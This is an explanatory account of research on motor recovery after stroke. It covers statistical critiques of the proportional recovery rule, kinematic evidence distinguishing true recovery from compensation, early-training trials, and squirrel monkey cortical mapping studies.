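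A strong correlation can therefore leave it unclear how well anyone could have predicted the outcomes. The first report of proportional recovery from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, gave a correlation of about −0.9 and a spread ratio of about 0.48. Hope and colleagues put these figures into the formula and found that *r*, the correlation between initial and final scores, could be either about 0.78 or about zero.

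### The same errors, measured against two yardsticks

A patient's predicted final score is the initial score plus the predicted gain. If the predicted gain is 5 points too high, so is the predicted final score. The two predictions therefore have the same error for each patient, but the percentage of variation they explain can differ enormously because it compares the errors with the spread of the gains in one case and of the final scores in the other.

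For example, if the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the gains 20 and the final scores 6.2, then the errors make up about 6% of the variance in the gains (25/400) and about 65% of the variance in the final scores (25/38). The same predictions would therefore explain about 94% of the variance in the gains but about 35% of the variance in the final scores.

Those percentages match the results from the Winters patients. Goldsmith and colleagues reanalysed a slightly enlarged version of the dataset in 2022 and found that the rule explained 35% of the variation in the recoverers' final scores. Applying the formula above to their published figures shows that the initial score still explains 94% of the variation in the gains. Both percentages are correct, but the 35% is the relevant one for a patient who asks how well the arm will work in six months.

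### The ceiling at 66 points

Coupling would be a problem even on a scale without limits. The Fugl-Meyer scale stops at 66, and this creates a further difficulty.

Hope and colleagues simulated patients whose initial scores were spread evenly from 0 to 65 and who all improved by exactly 33 points, with final scores capped at 66. A patient who started at 10 finished at 43, while one who started at 50 could gain only 16 points. Apart from the cap, recovery did not depend on the size of the deficit, yet the initial score correlated at −0.90 with the gain. It also correlated at 0.89 with the final score, so reporting both correlations would not have exposed the problem. Fitting the rule's own equation, a straight line through zero, to these data gives a slope of just under 0.7.

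Real patients' scores do cluster at the top of the scale. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a large 2021 study by Lee and colleagues in which more than half of all patients reached the maximum score, including more than 60% of those who had started above 46. They object that the study left out patients with no hand movement at day 7, which probably excluded many of those least likely to reach the maximum. But they agree that the scale distinguishes poorly between mildly impaired patients.

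Bowman, Bonkhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Inflated Estimates of Proportional Recovery from Stroke*, treat the ceiling and the coupling as parts of one problem. The ceiling narrows the spread of final scores, which pushes the correlation toward −1 regardless of how the patients recovered. Bowman later argued that the only safe remedy is to discard patients who reach the ceiling, but this removes many of those who recovered best.

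### Removing the non-fitters afterwards

Hope and colleagues found only one study that had published every patient's scores, a study of 30 patients by Zarahn and colleagues. Its results depend heavily on which patients are excluded.

| | All 30 patients | 23 patients, without non-fitters |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of final scores ÷ spread of initial scores | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Correlation of initial score with gain | −0.49 | −0.95 |
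| Correlation of initial score with final score | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Removing seven patients raised the share of variation in recovery explained by the initial score from about a quarter to nine-tenths, but it made final scores slightly harder to predict. The seven had finished with low scores, and without them the final scores clustered near the top.

Senesh and Reinkensmeyer (2019), in *Breaking Proportional Recovery After Stroke*, asked why non-fitters exist if coupling makes the pattern more likely. Part of the answer is that coupling affects a statistic, not how patients recover, and non-fitters weaken that statistic by widening the spread of the final scores.

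Setting patients aside is reasonable if something other than their recovery identifies them, such as the muscle response that Byblow and colleagues used. Many studies instead identified non-fitters by how little they had recovered. Some used cluster analysis, which groups similar cases. In *Taking proportional out of recovery* (2018), Hawe and colleagues pooled the scores of 373 patients from several studies and argued that even random recovery would produce the pattern.

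Lohse, Hawe and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical considerations for drawing conclusions about recovery*, extended this work using the same 373 patients. Across all patients, each extra point of initial deficit went with an average of 0.42 points more recovery. For the 254 whom the original studies had classed as fitters, the figure was 0.77. Lohse and colleagues then built an artificial population with realistic initial scores in which every possible amount of recovery was equally likely, so no patient followed any rule. They drew samples from it, used cluster analysis to divide each one into two groups, and called the group with the larger average gain the fitters. In samples of 373, the fitters' slope averaged 0.78, and in 54% of them it was at least as steep as the real fitters' slope.

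The slope is therefore not evidence for the rule when the patients were sorted in this way. But even random recovery in these simulations is proportional on average. If a patient with a deficit of 40 points is equally likely to gain anything from 0 to 40, the average gain is 20, and with a deficit of 10 it is 5, so these simulated patients regain on average half of what they lost. Real proportional recovery would differ in how tightly individuals cluster around the average, which the slope does not measure.

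Goldsmith and colleagues tested this directly by comparing how tightly the Winters patients formed two groups with how tightly simulated random recoverers did. The real patients were far more clustered (p < 0.001), with one band close to the 70% line and a separate group of severely impaired patients who barely improved. Lohse and colleagues had also noticed the separate group and suggested that the scale itself may create it, because patients seldom score in the middle of the range. That may explain part of the gap, but it would not explain why a magnetic pulse delivered in the first days can be used to predict with fair accuracy which group a patient will end up in.

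### The rule's defenders

Kundert and colleagues replied to Hope and Hawe in 2019 that the existing data were largely consistent with the rule as a description of populations, and that the critics had focused on the less settled question of predicting individual recovery. Lohse and colleagues rejected the first claim because their simulated populations had produced the same slopes, but they agreed with Kundert and colleagues that the field needed new methods of analysis.

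Chong and colleagues offered a more radical defence, arguing that coupling of the true scores is only a matter of notation. If the gain, *Y* − *X*, is called *Z*, the correlation between *X* and *Y* − *X* becomes the correlation between *X* and *Z*, in which nothing appears twice. Conversely, the uncontroversial correlation between initial and final scores can be written as one between *X* and *X* + *Z*, which looks coupled. Neither correlation changes in value when it is rewritten. They also showed that regressing gain on deficit is equivalent to regressing final score on initial score, because the two slopes always add up to 1.

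| Slope of gain against deficit | Slope of final against initial score | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Everyone gains about the same amount |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | The proportional recovery rule |
| 1 | 0 | The starting point has no bearing on the final score |

The algebra is right, and it identifies the mistake more precisely than the word "coupling" does. The 94% was correct for gains, but people read it as describing outcomes. Chong and colleagues accept that measurement error is a different problem, though they think its effect is negligible in most studies. If an examiner scores a patient 3 points too low at the start, the deficit and the gain both come out 3 points too large.

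Chong and colleagues are also untroubled by the ceiling. People generally improve after a stroke and cannot regain more than they lost, so in their view a simulation with these limits should produce a proportional pattern. But if the pattern follows from the fact that patients improve towards a limit, it is not much of a discovery, and they concede that the rule is valid but less meaningful than people once thought. The limit of the scale is also different from the limit of recovery. A patient who reaches the maximum score of 66 may still be clumsy with buttons and go on improving, but the examiner could not record it.

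### Comparing the rule with its rivals

It has been more productive to test which description of recovery best predicts outcomes in patients whose data were not used to fit it. Two groups on opposite sides of the dispute ran such tests, and their results were more similar than their disagreement might suggest.

In *Bringing proportional recovery into proportion* (2020), Bonkhoff, Hope and colleagues, who were critics of the rule, fitted several models of recovery. They excluded non-recoverers and the mildly impaired patients most likely to reach the scale's maximum score. The proportional rule was among the best-performing models, but it explained only 21% of the variation in final scores.

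Goldsmith and colleagues then compared five models in three datasets, using only the patients classed as recoverers. One model predicted the same final score for everybody. Another predicted the same gain for everybody, up to the ceiling, as in the simulation by Hope and colleagues. The others were the proportional rule, an exponential curve and a curve that could take almost any smooth shape. Goldsmith's group fitted each model to a random 80% of the patients, predicted the scores of the remaining 20%, and repeated this 1,000 times.

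The equal-gain model did worse than the other models. The rule predicted about as well as the two curves, and perhaps slightly better in two of the datasets. The table gives Goldsmith and colleagues' figures for the recoverers, except for the column on gains, which comes from applying the coupling formula to their results.

| Dataset | Patients in all | How the study identified recoverers | Variation in gains explained | Variation in final scores explained |
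|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stinear and Byblow | 157 | Muscle response to a magnetic pulse | 62% | 55% |
| Winters | 223 | Cluster analysis of recovery | 94% | 35% |
| Zarahn | 30 | Initial score above 10 | 90% | 56% |

The first dataset combines the patients of Byblow and colleagues with those in *Proportional Motor Recovery After Stroke* (Stinear, Byblow and colleagues, 2017), which also included people with brain haemorrhages or earlier strokes. Its recoverers were not chosen based on their outcomes, and it lacks the striking figure for gains. Better selection is probably only part of the reason, because Byblow and colleagues took their first score at two weeks instead of two days, and some patients had already recovered a good deal by two weeks.

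The journal published the paper with its reviews, including those by Tu, Bowman and Hope. Bowman had first objected that equal gains with a ceiling could produce the same correlations and spreads. After the revision, he wrote that the model comparison had convincingly answered this objection. But he still thought there was only weak evidence that the rule beats the two curves, because their errors overlapped heavily. Hope was less impressed, writing that he and his colleagues had never claimed the rule was irrelevant and that Bonkhoff's team had already reached much the same conclusion. He also remained sceptical of the percentages because Goldsmith and colleagues had kept patients who started near the ceiling.

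Another way to address the problem is to measure patients more than twice. The mixture model of van der Vliet and colleagues, described earlier, used about six measurements per patient and fitted whole recovery curves. They argued that mathematical coupling could not affect it, since it never correlates a starting score with a change. Goldsmith and colleagues disagree. A model that gives each patient a separate starting level and rate of improvement must also estimate the correlation between them, and that estimate will again be −0.71 if initial and final scores are unrelated but equally spread. They still welcome the approach, because repeated measurements reduce the effect of errors and reveal non-recoverers sooner.

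None of van der Vliet's five subgroups achieved close to 70% of their possible improvement. If those subgroups are real, the 70% figure describes a mixed group in which most patients recover considerably more or less than that.

### Groups, individuals and the idea of a common process

Whether the rule describes groups, whether it predicts individuals and whether it reveals a mechanism are separate questions, and the evidence on them differs.

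The proportional recovery rule describes groups fairly well. Among patients whose corticospinal tract still works, those with larger deficits gain more points, and the rule captures this about as accurately as more complicated curves do. Hope and colleagues point to one exception, a group of 76 patients, including non-fitters, whose gains had almost no relation to their initial scores. The exact figure of 70% deserves little weight, since estimates range from about 60 to 80% across studies, and Chong and colleagues note that the slope depends on the scale.

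The rule is much weaker for individuals. If it explains 35% of the variance in final scores, its errors are still about 80% as widely spread as they would be if the doctor predicted the group average for every patient (√0.65 ≈ 0.81). With Bonkhoff's 21%, the figure is nearly 90%. Both figures apply only to patients already known to be recoverers. A patient who starts at 6 might finish at 48 or at 10, depending on which group they belong to, and the rule can't identify the group. Hope and colleagues worried that if doctors believed the initial score had largely settled the outcome, they might conclude that therapy could make no difference.

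Researchers still use the rule for individual patients. *Enhancing upper limb motor recovery prediction after acute stroke using EEG and subacute data* uses it as the benchmark for a new prediction model based on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. In its two patient groups, 6 of 23 and 6 of 17 were non-recoverers. The protocol for a drug trial, *Effect of Early Treatment of Spasticity After Stroke on Motor Recovery*, sets an initial score of 11 as the cutoff between likely recoverers and the rest. The cutoff is convenient, but it will misclassify the severely impaired patients who go on to recover.

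*Predictive value of motor-evoked potentials for upper limb functional outcomes in acute ischemic stroke* divides each patient's gain by the deficit and presents this as a way to account for the ceiling effect. The ratio can't do that, because a patient who reaches the maximum of 66 scores 100% however much further the arm improves. The ratio is also unstable for mild strokes. A patient who starts at 62 has a deficit of 4 points, so a one-point examiner error in the final score changes the result by 25 percentage points.

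The argument for a common mechanism was the most ambitious, and it has been weakened the most. It rested on similar proportions of recovery across many different tests, but Lohse and colleagues observe that all of these tests have a lowest and a highest possible score, which alone can produce a similar pattern. In 2015, Krakauer and Marshall had already raised the possibility that the same real improvement adds more points at the bottom of the scale than at the top, in which case patients who all improve equally would appear to recover in proportion to their deficits. They thought this called for care in inferring a mechanism from the rule, but did not make the rule useless. Winters and colleagues found that non-fitters for neglect, a failure to notice things on one side, were also non-fitters for the arm. A common process could explain this, but so could the fact that large strokes do more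 damage of every kind.

Recovery's dependence on the corticospinal tract is better evidence about mechanism than the 70% figure. Patients whose motor cortex can no longer drive the arm muscles mostly recover badly, so their other pathways are seldom an adequate replacement. A muscle response to cortical stimulation, however, shows only that some fibres still carry signals from the stimulated area. These could be M1 fibres that were temporarily silent, surviving fibres whose connections have grown stronger, or fibres from premotor cortex.

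Chong and colleagues cite a finding that bears more directly on premotor cortex. Guggisberg and colleagues found that, two to four weeks after the stroke, electrical activity in ventral premotor cortex and M1 of the damaged hemisphere was less closely synchronised in non-fitters than in fitters. Cooperation between the two areas might help the arm to recover, but severe damage to M1 would also reduce its synchrony with neighbouring areas, whether or not they had taken over any of its functions.

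## Reaching after stroke: the same movement or a new way of doing it

A clinical score can rise because the old movements have come back or because the patient has found other ways to pass the test. Researchers have to record the movements themselves to tell which happened, because better statistics can't separate the two. Some of the clearest evidence that scores and movements can diverge comes from rats.

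### Rats that get the pellet another way

In the usual test, a rat learns to reach for single food pellets and grasp them with one paw. After damage to its motor cortex, it misses many of them. If experimenters then train the impaired limb, the rat's success rate often returns to about its old level, according to *Automated Assessment of Endpoint and Kinematic Features of Skilled Reaching in Rats*. Judged only by the number of pellets it grasps, the rat would seem fully recovered.

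The neuroscientist Ian Whishaw filmed such rats and found that they succeeded by moving the limb and body differently. For instance, a rat that has trouble turning its paw at the wrist can turn more of its body instead. Nudo cites Whishaw's work to support the view that compensation may account for much of what looks like spontaneous recovery.

Whishaw divided each filmed reach into about ten component movements and judged whether each one was normal, abnormal or absent. This takes a long time, and two observers may not agree. Tracking only the path of the paw is quicker but can miss faults in how the rat aims, closes or turns it, according to *Optogenetically stimulating intact rat corticospinal tract post-stroke restores motor control*. That study introduced software that compares the changing shape of the paw, frame by frame, with healthy grasps. Some of the rats had received a therapy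 in which light activated the undamaged corticospinal tract. Four to five weeks after the stroke, these rats had regained both their aim and the usual sequence of paw postures, so compensation is not inevitable.

Counting reaches and pellets can give a cruder sign of compensation without film. *Long-term functional recovery and compensation after cerebral ischemia in rats* counted successful reaches separately from all the pellets a rat obtained. On day 25, untreated rats still made fewer successful reaches than uninjured ones, yet they were obtaining the pellets. The researchers took this gap as a sign of compensation. A clumsy version of the old movement might produce the same gap, which is a reason to film the animals as well, as the researchers did on days 6 and 25.

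Squirrel monkeys also alter their grasp after a small infarct. In macaques with cortical lesions, Hoogewoud and colleagues found that the three animals that recovered best on one pellet task had kept their earlier mix of movement types, while the three that recovered worst had changed it.

### Leaning instead of straightening the elbow

A person reaching for a cup can straighten the elbow or bend forward from the hips. Healthy people mostly straighten the elbow and bend only a little. After a stroke, people often rely more on the trunk. Cirstea and Levin (2000) is a standard reference for this shift. *Movement Component Analysis of Reaching Strategies in Individuals With Stroke* later measured how much each joint contributed. In a forward reach, the shoulder and elbow contributed less in patients than in healthy people, and the trunk contributed significantly more. When patients brought a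 hand to the mouth, they bent the shoulder and elbow less and compensated by hitching up the shoulder and lifting the arm out to the side.

*Upper limb kinematics during the first year after stroke* shows how long such habits can last. It measured how patients moved when drinking from a glass at intervals over a year, and compared them with healthy people who did the task once. The figures are medians.

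| Measure | Healthy people | Patients on day 3 | Patients later in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the task | 6.4 s | 9.4 s | Almost normal after day 10 |
| Peak speed of the hand | 62.2 cm/s | 45.0 cm/s | Lower up to week 4 |
| Peak speed of elbow movement | 103.3°/s | 75.2°/s | Different at every visit |
| Sideways lift of the arm | 29.6° | 34.6° | Different at every visit |
| Movement of the trunk | 28.8 mm | 42.5 mm | Different at every visit |

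An examiner who only timed these patients would have judged them close to normal within a month, but their elbow and trunk movements while drinking were still different a year later. On day 3, the extra trunk movement was only about 14 mm, which would be hard to see by eye.

Thrane, Alt Murphy and Sunnerhagen (2018), in *Recovery of kinematic arm function in well-performing people with subacute stroke*, note that even people with complete or nearly complete recovery on clinical scales still show some abnormal movement at three months. In *Elbow Extension Predicts Motor Impairment and Performance after Stroke*, patients who could straighten the elbow further also tended to finish tasks faster. A faster time is therefore weak evidence of better elbow movement across a group, and weaker still for one patient, who may just be leaning forward more quickly.

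### Defining recovery at three levels

Mindy Levin, Jeffrey Kleim and Steven Wolf tried to settle the vocabulary in *What Do Motor "Recovery" and "Compensation" Mean in Patients Following Stroke?* (2009). They defined both words separately for neurons, movements and tasks. In paraphrase:

| Level | Recovery | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Tissue that stopped working after the injury works again | Tissue acquires a function it did not have before |
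| Movement | The person makes the movement as before | The person makes the old movement in a new way |
| Task | The person reaches the goal with the usual part of the body | The person reaches the goal with a different part |

By these definitions, vicarious takeover is a form of compensation, even if it restores the old movement perfectly. The patient in the earlier example, who leans forward to reach a glass, can do the task again but has not regained the old movement.

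The definitions are harder to apply to a real patient, because hardly anyone has a recording of how they reached before their stroke. Researchers instead compare the patient's reach with that of healthy people or with the patient's other arm. Healthy people vary, though. In the drinking study, their trunk movement ranged from about 20 to 43 mm between the reported quantiles, and the median patient on day 3 fell just inside that range. The amount of leaning can therefore distinguish the groups without showing whether a particular patient is compensating. The other arm is also an imperfect standard, because a stroke can slightly impair it.

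It can also be unclear whether an abnormal feature of a movement is a strategy or part of the damage. *Quantifying Quality of Reaching Movements Longitudinally Post-Stroke* describes a 2010 study in which Konczak and colleagues found that patients pointed more slowly than healthy people, whether they were aiming at a target or into the air. If the patients had slowed down to be accurate, they should have sped up when there was no target. Konczak's group concluded that slowness is not in itself compensation.

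Another problem is that whether a patient has recovered or is compensating can depend on how specifically the task is defined. Caronni and colleagues give the example of a patient who moves a glass using the unaffected arm. If the task is to move the glass, the patient has recovered the ability, but if the task is to move it with the affected arm, the same patient is compensating.

The definitions also leave out some changes in neurons. If surviving corticospinal fibres strengthen their connections, for example, this isn't recovery of lost tissue, because the fibres never stopped working, but they haven't acquired a new function either. Researchers can also seldom tell which neurons changed in a living patient.

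Caronni and colleagues propose measuring how deep recovery goes instead of choosing between recovery and compensation. They divide the motor system into six levels, from behaviour down to neurons, and ask at each level whether a specific variable has returned to its normal range during a specific task. This avoids a single judgement about the patient and makes clear what a researcher has to measure. The method still depends on knowing the normal range, though, so the overlap between patients and healthy people remains a problem.

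### Reaching without gravity or leaning

A patient may fail to reach a shelf because they are too weak to lift the arm or because the brain cannot coordinate the shoulder and elbow. In *A Short and Distinct Time Window for Recovery of Arm Motor Control*, Cortes, Goldsmith and colleagues (2017) designed a test to isolate the second problem, which they call a loss of motor control.

The researchers secured each patient's trunk to a high-backed chair so the patient could not lean. They splinted the hand and forearm and rested the arm on an air sled that glided over a glass table with almost no friction, so the patient did not need to hold the arm up. A mirror hid the arm, and a cursor showed the position of the hand. In each of 80 reaches, the patient tried to move the cursor straight to one of eight targets 8 cm away.

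Cortes and colleagues did not choose one feature, such as speed or accuracy, to score. They reduced the whole path of each reach to a few numbers and calculated how far these lay from the reaches of 12 healthy volunteers. The measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance. When the numbers vary independently of one another, it is

*d*² = sum of (*xᵢ* − *mᵢ*)² / *sᵢ*²

where *xᵢ* is one of the numbers describing the patient's reach, *mᵢ* is its average in healthy people and *sᵢ* is its standard deviation in healthy people. A difference of 2 cm counts for a lot where healthy reaches hardly vary and for little where they vary widely. A new and effective way of reaching would still score badly if healthy people don't reach that way.

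The study followed 18 patients for a year and also gave them three clinical tests. These were the Fugl-Meyer scale, a test of biceps strength, and the Action Research Arm Test (ARAT), which scores grasping, gripping, pinching and larger arm movements from 0 to 57.

| Measure | Change from week 1.5 to 5 | Change from week 5 to 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from healthy reaches (lower is better) | −18.4 | +1.7, not significant |
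| Fugl-Meyer score | +8.2 | +10.1 |
| ARAT score | +9.7 | +10.0 |
| Biceps strength, in standard deviations | +0.57 | +0.94 |

Control stopped improving at week 5, while the clinical measures gained about as much afterwards as before. The patients' reaches remained abnormal at every visit, so their control still had room to improve. The reaching test left out the hand, but when Cortes and colleagues removed the hand and wrist items from the Fugl-Meyer scale, its time course stayed the same, so the later clinical gains did not come only from the hand.

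Their preferred explanation is that patients kept getting stronger. They point to evidence that other pathways from the brain to the spinal cord can restore strength without restoring control. If they are right, those pathways partly substitute for the lost corticospinal fibres, enough to raise an arm but not to guide it accurately. They acknowledge that this part of their argument is speculative. Biceps strength and the clinical scores rose over the same months, but this does not show that one caused the other. Some of the ARAT gain could also be compensation.

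The fifth week may not be a firm limit, because only nine patients completed all five visits and the half with the worst control at week 5 seemed to improve a little afterwards (a change of −6.9, P = 0.08). The unaffected arm's reaches also became 3.5 points closer to healthy reaches between the first two visits. Cortes and colleagues see this as recovery from a slight impairment, but familiarity with the apparatus could contribute. Familiarity would not explain most of the weak arm's change, which was five times as large.

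Later studies put the plateau at different times. *Impairments of the ipsilesional upper-extremity in the first 6-months post-stroke*, which found the week-12 plateau mentioned earlier, used a similar robotic task with more patients. *Hand Dominance Influences Motor Recovery Trajectories Following Stroke*, published in September 2026, followed 20 patients and came closer to the original result. Most of its movement measures improved only between days 15 and 30, whereas Fugl-Meyer and ARAT scores rose until day 45. But smoothness improved again between days 60 and 120. Control probably levels off before the clinical scores, at least in milder cases, but the timing depends on the patients and on what researchers measure.

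### Can early training restore the movement?

If control returns mainly in the first weeks, intensive training at that time might restore more of it. Krakauer, Kitago and colleagues (2021) tested this in the SMARTS2 trial, reported in *Comparing a novel neuroanimation experience to conventional therapy*. They randomised 24 patients with moderate to severe arm weakness, all within six weeks of a stroke, into two groups. One group steered a virtual dolphin by moving the weak arm while a robotic frame supported the arm's weight. The other had conventional occupational therapy, in which therapists discouraged compensatory movements. The target for both groups was 30 hours of active training, usually over three weeks, in addition to ordinary care.

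The two groups improved by similar amounts on the Fugl-Meyer, the main outcome, and on the air-sled test of reaching. Their Fugl-Meyer gains differed by 1.3 points with a standard error of 5.2, so a sizeable difference in either direction remains possible. The trial screened 4,030 patients but recruited only half the number it had planned.

SMARTS2 did not randomise any patients to ordinary care alone, so Krakauer and colleagues tested whether the extra hours had helped by comparing their patients with matched patients from an earlier Dutch trial, who had received 30 minutes of therapy a day. The intensively trained patients gained 7.3 more points on the ARAT (P = 0.011) but only 1.4 more on the Fugl-Meyer scale (P = 0.56). The Dutch patients had not done the reaching test, so nobody knows whether their movements improved as much.

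Krakauer and colleagues nevertheless argue that the extra ARAT points reflect better control. They say the training could not have taught the dolphin group to compensate when grasping, because the group had not practised grasping objects. That is a fair point about the training sessions, but patients could have learned to compensate in ordinary therapy or at home, where the researchers did not track how they used their arms. ARAT scores were also correlated with the quality of reaching. Patients with better control may well do better on the ARAT, but the correlation does not show that the extra training improved their control. Another argument is that ARAT gains are larger when intensive therapy comes early. Spontaneous recovery is also fastest then, so the timing alone does not show that the gains reflect better control.

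The two scales may have given different results because the Fugl-Meyer scale gives much weight to the stereotyped couplings between joints. A patient might gain enough movement to reach a high shelf, and earn ARAT points, while the elbow still bends whenever the arm starts to lift. The ARAT also gives more weight to the fingers.

A larger trial did not reproduce the ARAT advantage. Byblow, Shanks and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing spontaneous recovery after stroke*, randomised 64 patients with signs of a working corticospinal tract to a version of the dolphin game or to extra conventional therapy, starting within two weeks of the stroke. The two groups again did equally well. Patients who completed the programme averaged about 15 hours of active arm therapy, compared with about four hours in a matched group from earlier studies at the same hospital. At three months the intensively trained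 patients averaged 41.2 on the ARAT and the earlier patients 43.3, and their Fugl-Meyer scores had risen by 20.9 and 21.9 points respectively. The dose was only about half that of SMARTS2, so a benefit from 30 hours remains possible, but neither trial shows that more training restores more normal movement.

The later trial also filmed patients reaching freely for five targets with each arm. It expressed the difference between the arms as

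(unaffected arm − affected arm) / (unaffected arm + affected arm)

For trunk tilt this index was −0.174 at one month, −0.094 at three months and −0.112 at six months, which works out to about 42%, 21% and 25% more tilt when patients reached with the affected arm. Between three and six months, the average ARAT score rose another three points without any measurable improvement in smoothness or trunk tilt.

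### Choosing what to measure

In 2019 an international group led by Gert Kwakkel published *Standardized measurement of quality of upper limb movement after stroke*. The paper recommends four tests of basic performance: reaching in a plane, moving the fingers individually, grip strength and precision grip. It also recommends recording one everyday task, drinking from a glass, in three dimensions. The combination makes sense because the simple tests can isolate motor control and the drinking task shows how a patient uses that control.

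Recent studies have measured movement differently. The 2026 trial by Byblow and colleagues combined three-dimensional reaching with a test in which patients squeezed or pinched a device to match a changing target force. *Compensation Strategies in Post-Stroke Individuals*, from December 2025, used wearable motion sensors and found less elbow movement and more trunk rotation, wrist movement and sideways lifting of the arm. Sensors and cameras could make such measurements practical outside specialised laboratories, but results from different tasks are hard to pool.

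| Measure | What it can detect | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Task success or time | Whether, or how fast, someone reaches the goal | Which movements they used |
| ARAT | Useful grasping, pinching and lifting | Whether a gain came from control, strength or compensation |
| Fugl-Meyer scale | Ability to move outside stereotyped couplings, with little influence from compensation | Whether control or strength against gravity improved; it is also a weak test of finger skill |
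| Biceps strength | Force at the elbow | Coordination |
| Trunk and joint movement in free reaching | Leaning and other substitutions | Whether one patient's pattern is new, without a recording from before the stroke |
| Smoothness of free reaching | Jerky or interrupted movement | How the joints share the work, or whether weakness is responsible |
| Supported reaching with the trunk fixed | Control of the shoulder and elbow | Finger control, and whether the patient leans in daily life |

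A reaching test that holds the trunk still can't show whether the patient would otherwise lean to reach. About half of the studies in *Quantifying Quality of Reaching Movements Longitudinally Post-Stroke* restrained the trunk to measure the arm on its own, and only three were designed to measure how the trunk compensated. A patient whose elbow control improves in the restrained test may still lean out of habit at the kitchen table. To find out, researchers would have to test the same patient with and without the restraint.

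## Squirrel monkeys: hand maps after a small infarct, with and without training

In the 1990s Randolph Nudo and his colleagues studied how both hand movement and the motor cortex changed in squirrel monkeys after a small infarct. They mapped each monkey's motor cortex, killed part of its hand area, and mapped the cortex again after the hand had recovered. In untrained monkeys the hand territory beside the infarct shrank, whereas in monkeys that trained soon after the infarct it survived or grew. Many researchers took this as evidence that training makes surviving cortex take over from the dead part. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, objected that the monkeys regained their dexterity whichever way the map had changed.

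### Wells, maps and infarcts

The experiment starts with a clear plastic board on the front of the monkey's cage. The board has wells of several sizes, the largest wide enough for the whole hand and the smallest for only one or two fingers. An experimenter drops in small flavoured pellets one at a time. Monkeys are clumsy at first, but Nudo writes that within one or two weeks they retrieve 500 to 600 pellets a day. The experimenters measure skill by counting how many times the monkey bends its fingers for each pellet it retrieves from a small well.

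They then sedate the monkey with ketamine and map M1 with the microelectrode method described earlier, testing points a quarter of a millimetre apart. The map is a patchwork of finger, wrist and forearm points, with shoulder points around most of the edge. One monkey's hand area can be more than twice the size of another's, so they have to compare each animal's later maps with its first.

Next, the experimenters cut off the blood supply to part of the hand area. The infarct typically destroyed about 30% of it, according to Nudo, Plautz and Frost (2001), in *Role of Adaptive Plasticity in Recovery of Function After Damage to Motor Cortex*. The infarcts measured 2.6 to 3.8 mm² in Friel and Nudo (1998), *Recovery of Motor Function After Focal Cortical Injury in Primates*. Each point on the grid stands for a sixteenth of a square millimetre, so these infarcts removed roughly 40 to 60 points.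 Most of the hand area survived beside the infarct. Glees and Cole had reported that the thumb reappeared in this kind of tissue.

Practice on the small wells enlarges the finger zones of healthy monkeys. Another healthy monkey, which had to turn an eye-bolt to get its food, gained wrist and forearm territory and lost finger territory. Hand use alone did not expand the finger area in monkeys that took pellets only from the largest well, with a grasp they already used every day.

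### Recovery with and without practice

Nudo and Milliken published the results for untrained monkeys in 1996. After the infarct, these animals did not practice on the wells and were not forced to use the weak hand. Many points near the infarct that had moved the fingers or wrist now moved the elbow or shoulder. Nudo, Plautz and Frost report that the spared hand area (the part outside the infarct) had lost more than half its extent after one month and was back to about 75% after four months. Makin and Krakauer report that dexterity returned to its old level in about two months.

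The map had therefore lost far more hand territory than the infarct destroyed. Glees and Cole had seen the reverse. Nudo later suggested that the demands on their monkeys after the operation might have brought the thumb area back.

In the same year, Nudo and colleagues tested whether practice could prevent the loss (*Neural Substrates for the Effects of Rehabilitative Training on Motor Recovery*, 1996). The monkeys wore a jacket that restricted the good arm, and from the fifth day after the infarct they practised on the wells with the weak hand. They regained their former skill about three to four weeks after the infarct. Spiessbach's magazine report on the experiment, *Exercising the Brain* (1997), lists four retrained monkeys, five with infarcts but no training, and four without infarcts. Makin and Krakauer mention maps from three retrained monkeys.

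The trained monkeys kept their spared hand area and gained about 10% on average. If a 3 mm² infarct covers 30% of a hand area, about 7 mm² remains, and a 10% gain is about eleven points on the grid. The hand area spread into former elbow and shoulder territory in only some of the animals, so the prevention of loss is a more dependable result than the expansion.

The jacket forced the monkeys to use the weak hand, which might have preserved the map even without practice on the wells. In 2000 Friel and colleagues tested this with monkeys that wore the jacket but had no training. Their hand areas shrank much as they did in untreated monkeys. In animals that wore the jacket continuously for up to a year, the hand area was still only 80% of its original size. Ordinary use made little difference to the map, as with the large well in healthy monkeys, so affecting the map seems to require practice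 at something difficult.

The timing of practice also matters. Barbay, Plautz and colleagues (2006), in *Behavioral and neurophysiological effects of delayed training following a small ischemic infarct*, waited a month after the infarct before retraining five monkeys. They mapped each animal before the infarct and again one and two months after it. By one month the spared hand area had shrunk greatly, and training did not restore it. But the monkeys recovered their skill about as well as monkeys in an earlier study that began training soon after the infarct.

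| After the infarct | Spared hand area, compared with before | Dexterity |
|---|---|---|
| No training, no jacket | Under 50% at one month, about 75% at four | Old level in about two months |
| Jacket, training from day five | About 110% on average | Old level in three to four weeks |
| Jacket, no training | About 80% after up to a year | No difference shown from other groups |
| Training from one month | Large loss at one month, still there at two | Similar to early training |

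### How the recovered monkeys used their fingers

A monkey might be using different movements even if it needs no more finger flexions per pellet than before. Nudo told Spiessbach that the untrained monkeys seemed to have recovered more slowly and had to find new ways to compensate, while the trained ones had relearned the old skill.

Friel and Nudo studied the movements of trained animals, and their results were less clear-cut. Before the infarct, each of their five monkeys settled on one pattern of movement for getting pellets out. Just after the infarct, the monkeys needed more finger flexions per pellet. About a month of training brought the number down again, and each monkey once more used a single pattern in most trials. All five appeared to have recovered their finger skill, but three were compensating, using a different pattern from the one they had used before the infarct.

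Friel and Nudo thought the outcome might depend on the infarct's relative size and exact location within the hand area. Other work makes this plausible, because the back of the hand area mainly receives signals from the skin, and the front mainly receives signals about limb position. Nudo describes monkeys with damage to the back of the hand area that reached for food but seemed not to know whether they were holding it, while monkeys with damage to the front had trouble with the reach itself. With only four or five animals in a group, a slight difference in infarct location could look like an effect of training.

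### Does recovery need the hand territory?

Makin and Krakauer build their objection on the contrast between the experiments. In their reading, dexterity returned to comparable levels with early training, with late training and with none, while the maps changed in radically different ways. Recovery therefore cannot depend on an expanded hand map. They add that in two studies of animals learning a skill, the map expanded for a time and then contracted again, although the animals kept the skill. They conclude that a changed map is at best a marker that training has taken place. (Their wider case, that cortex does not take on new functions after injury, rests on much more than these monkeys.)

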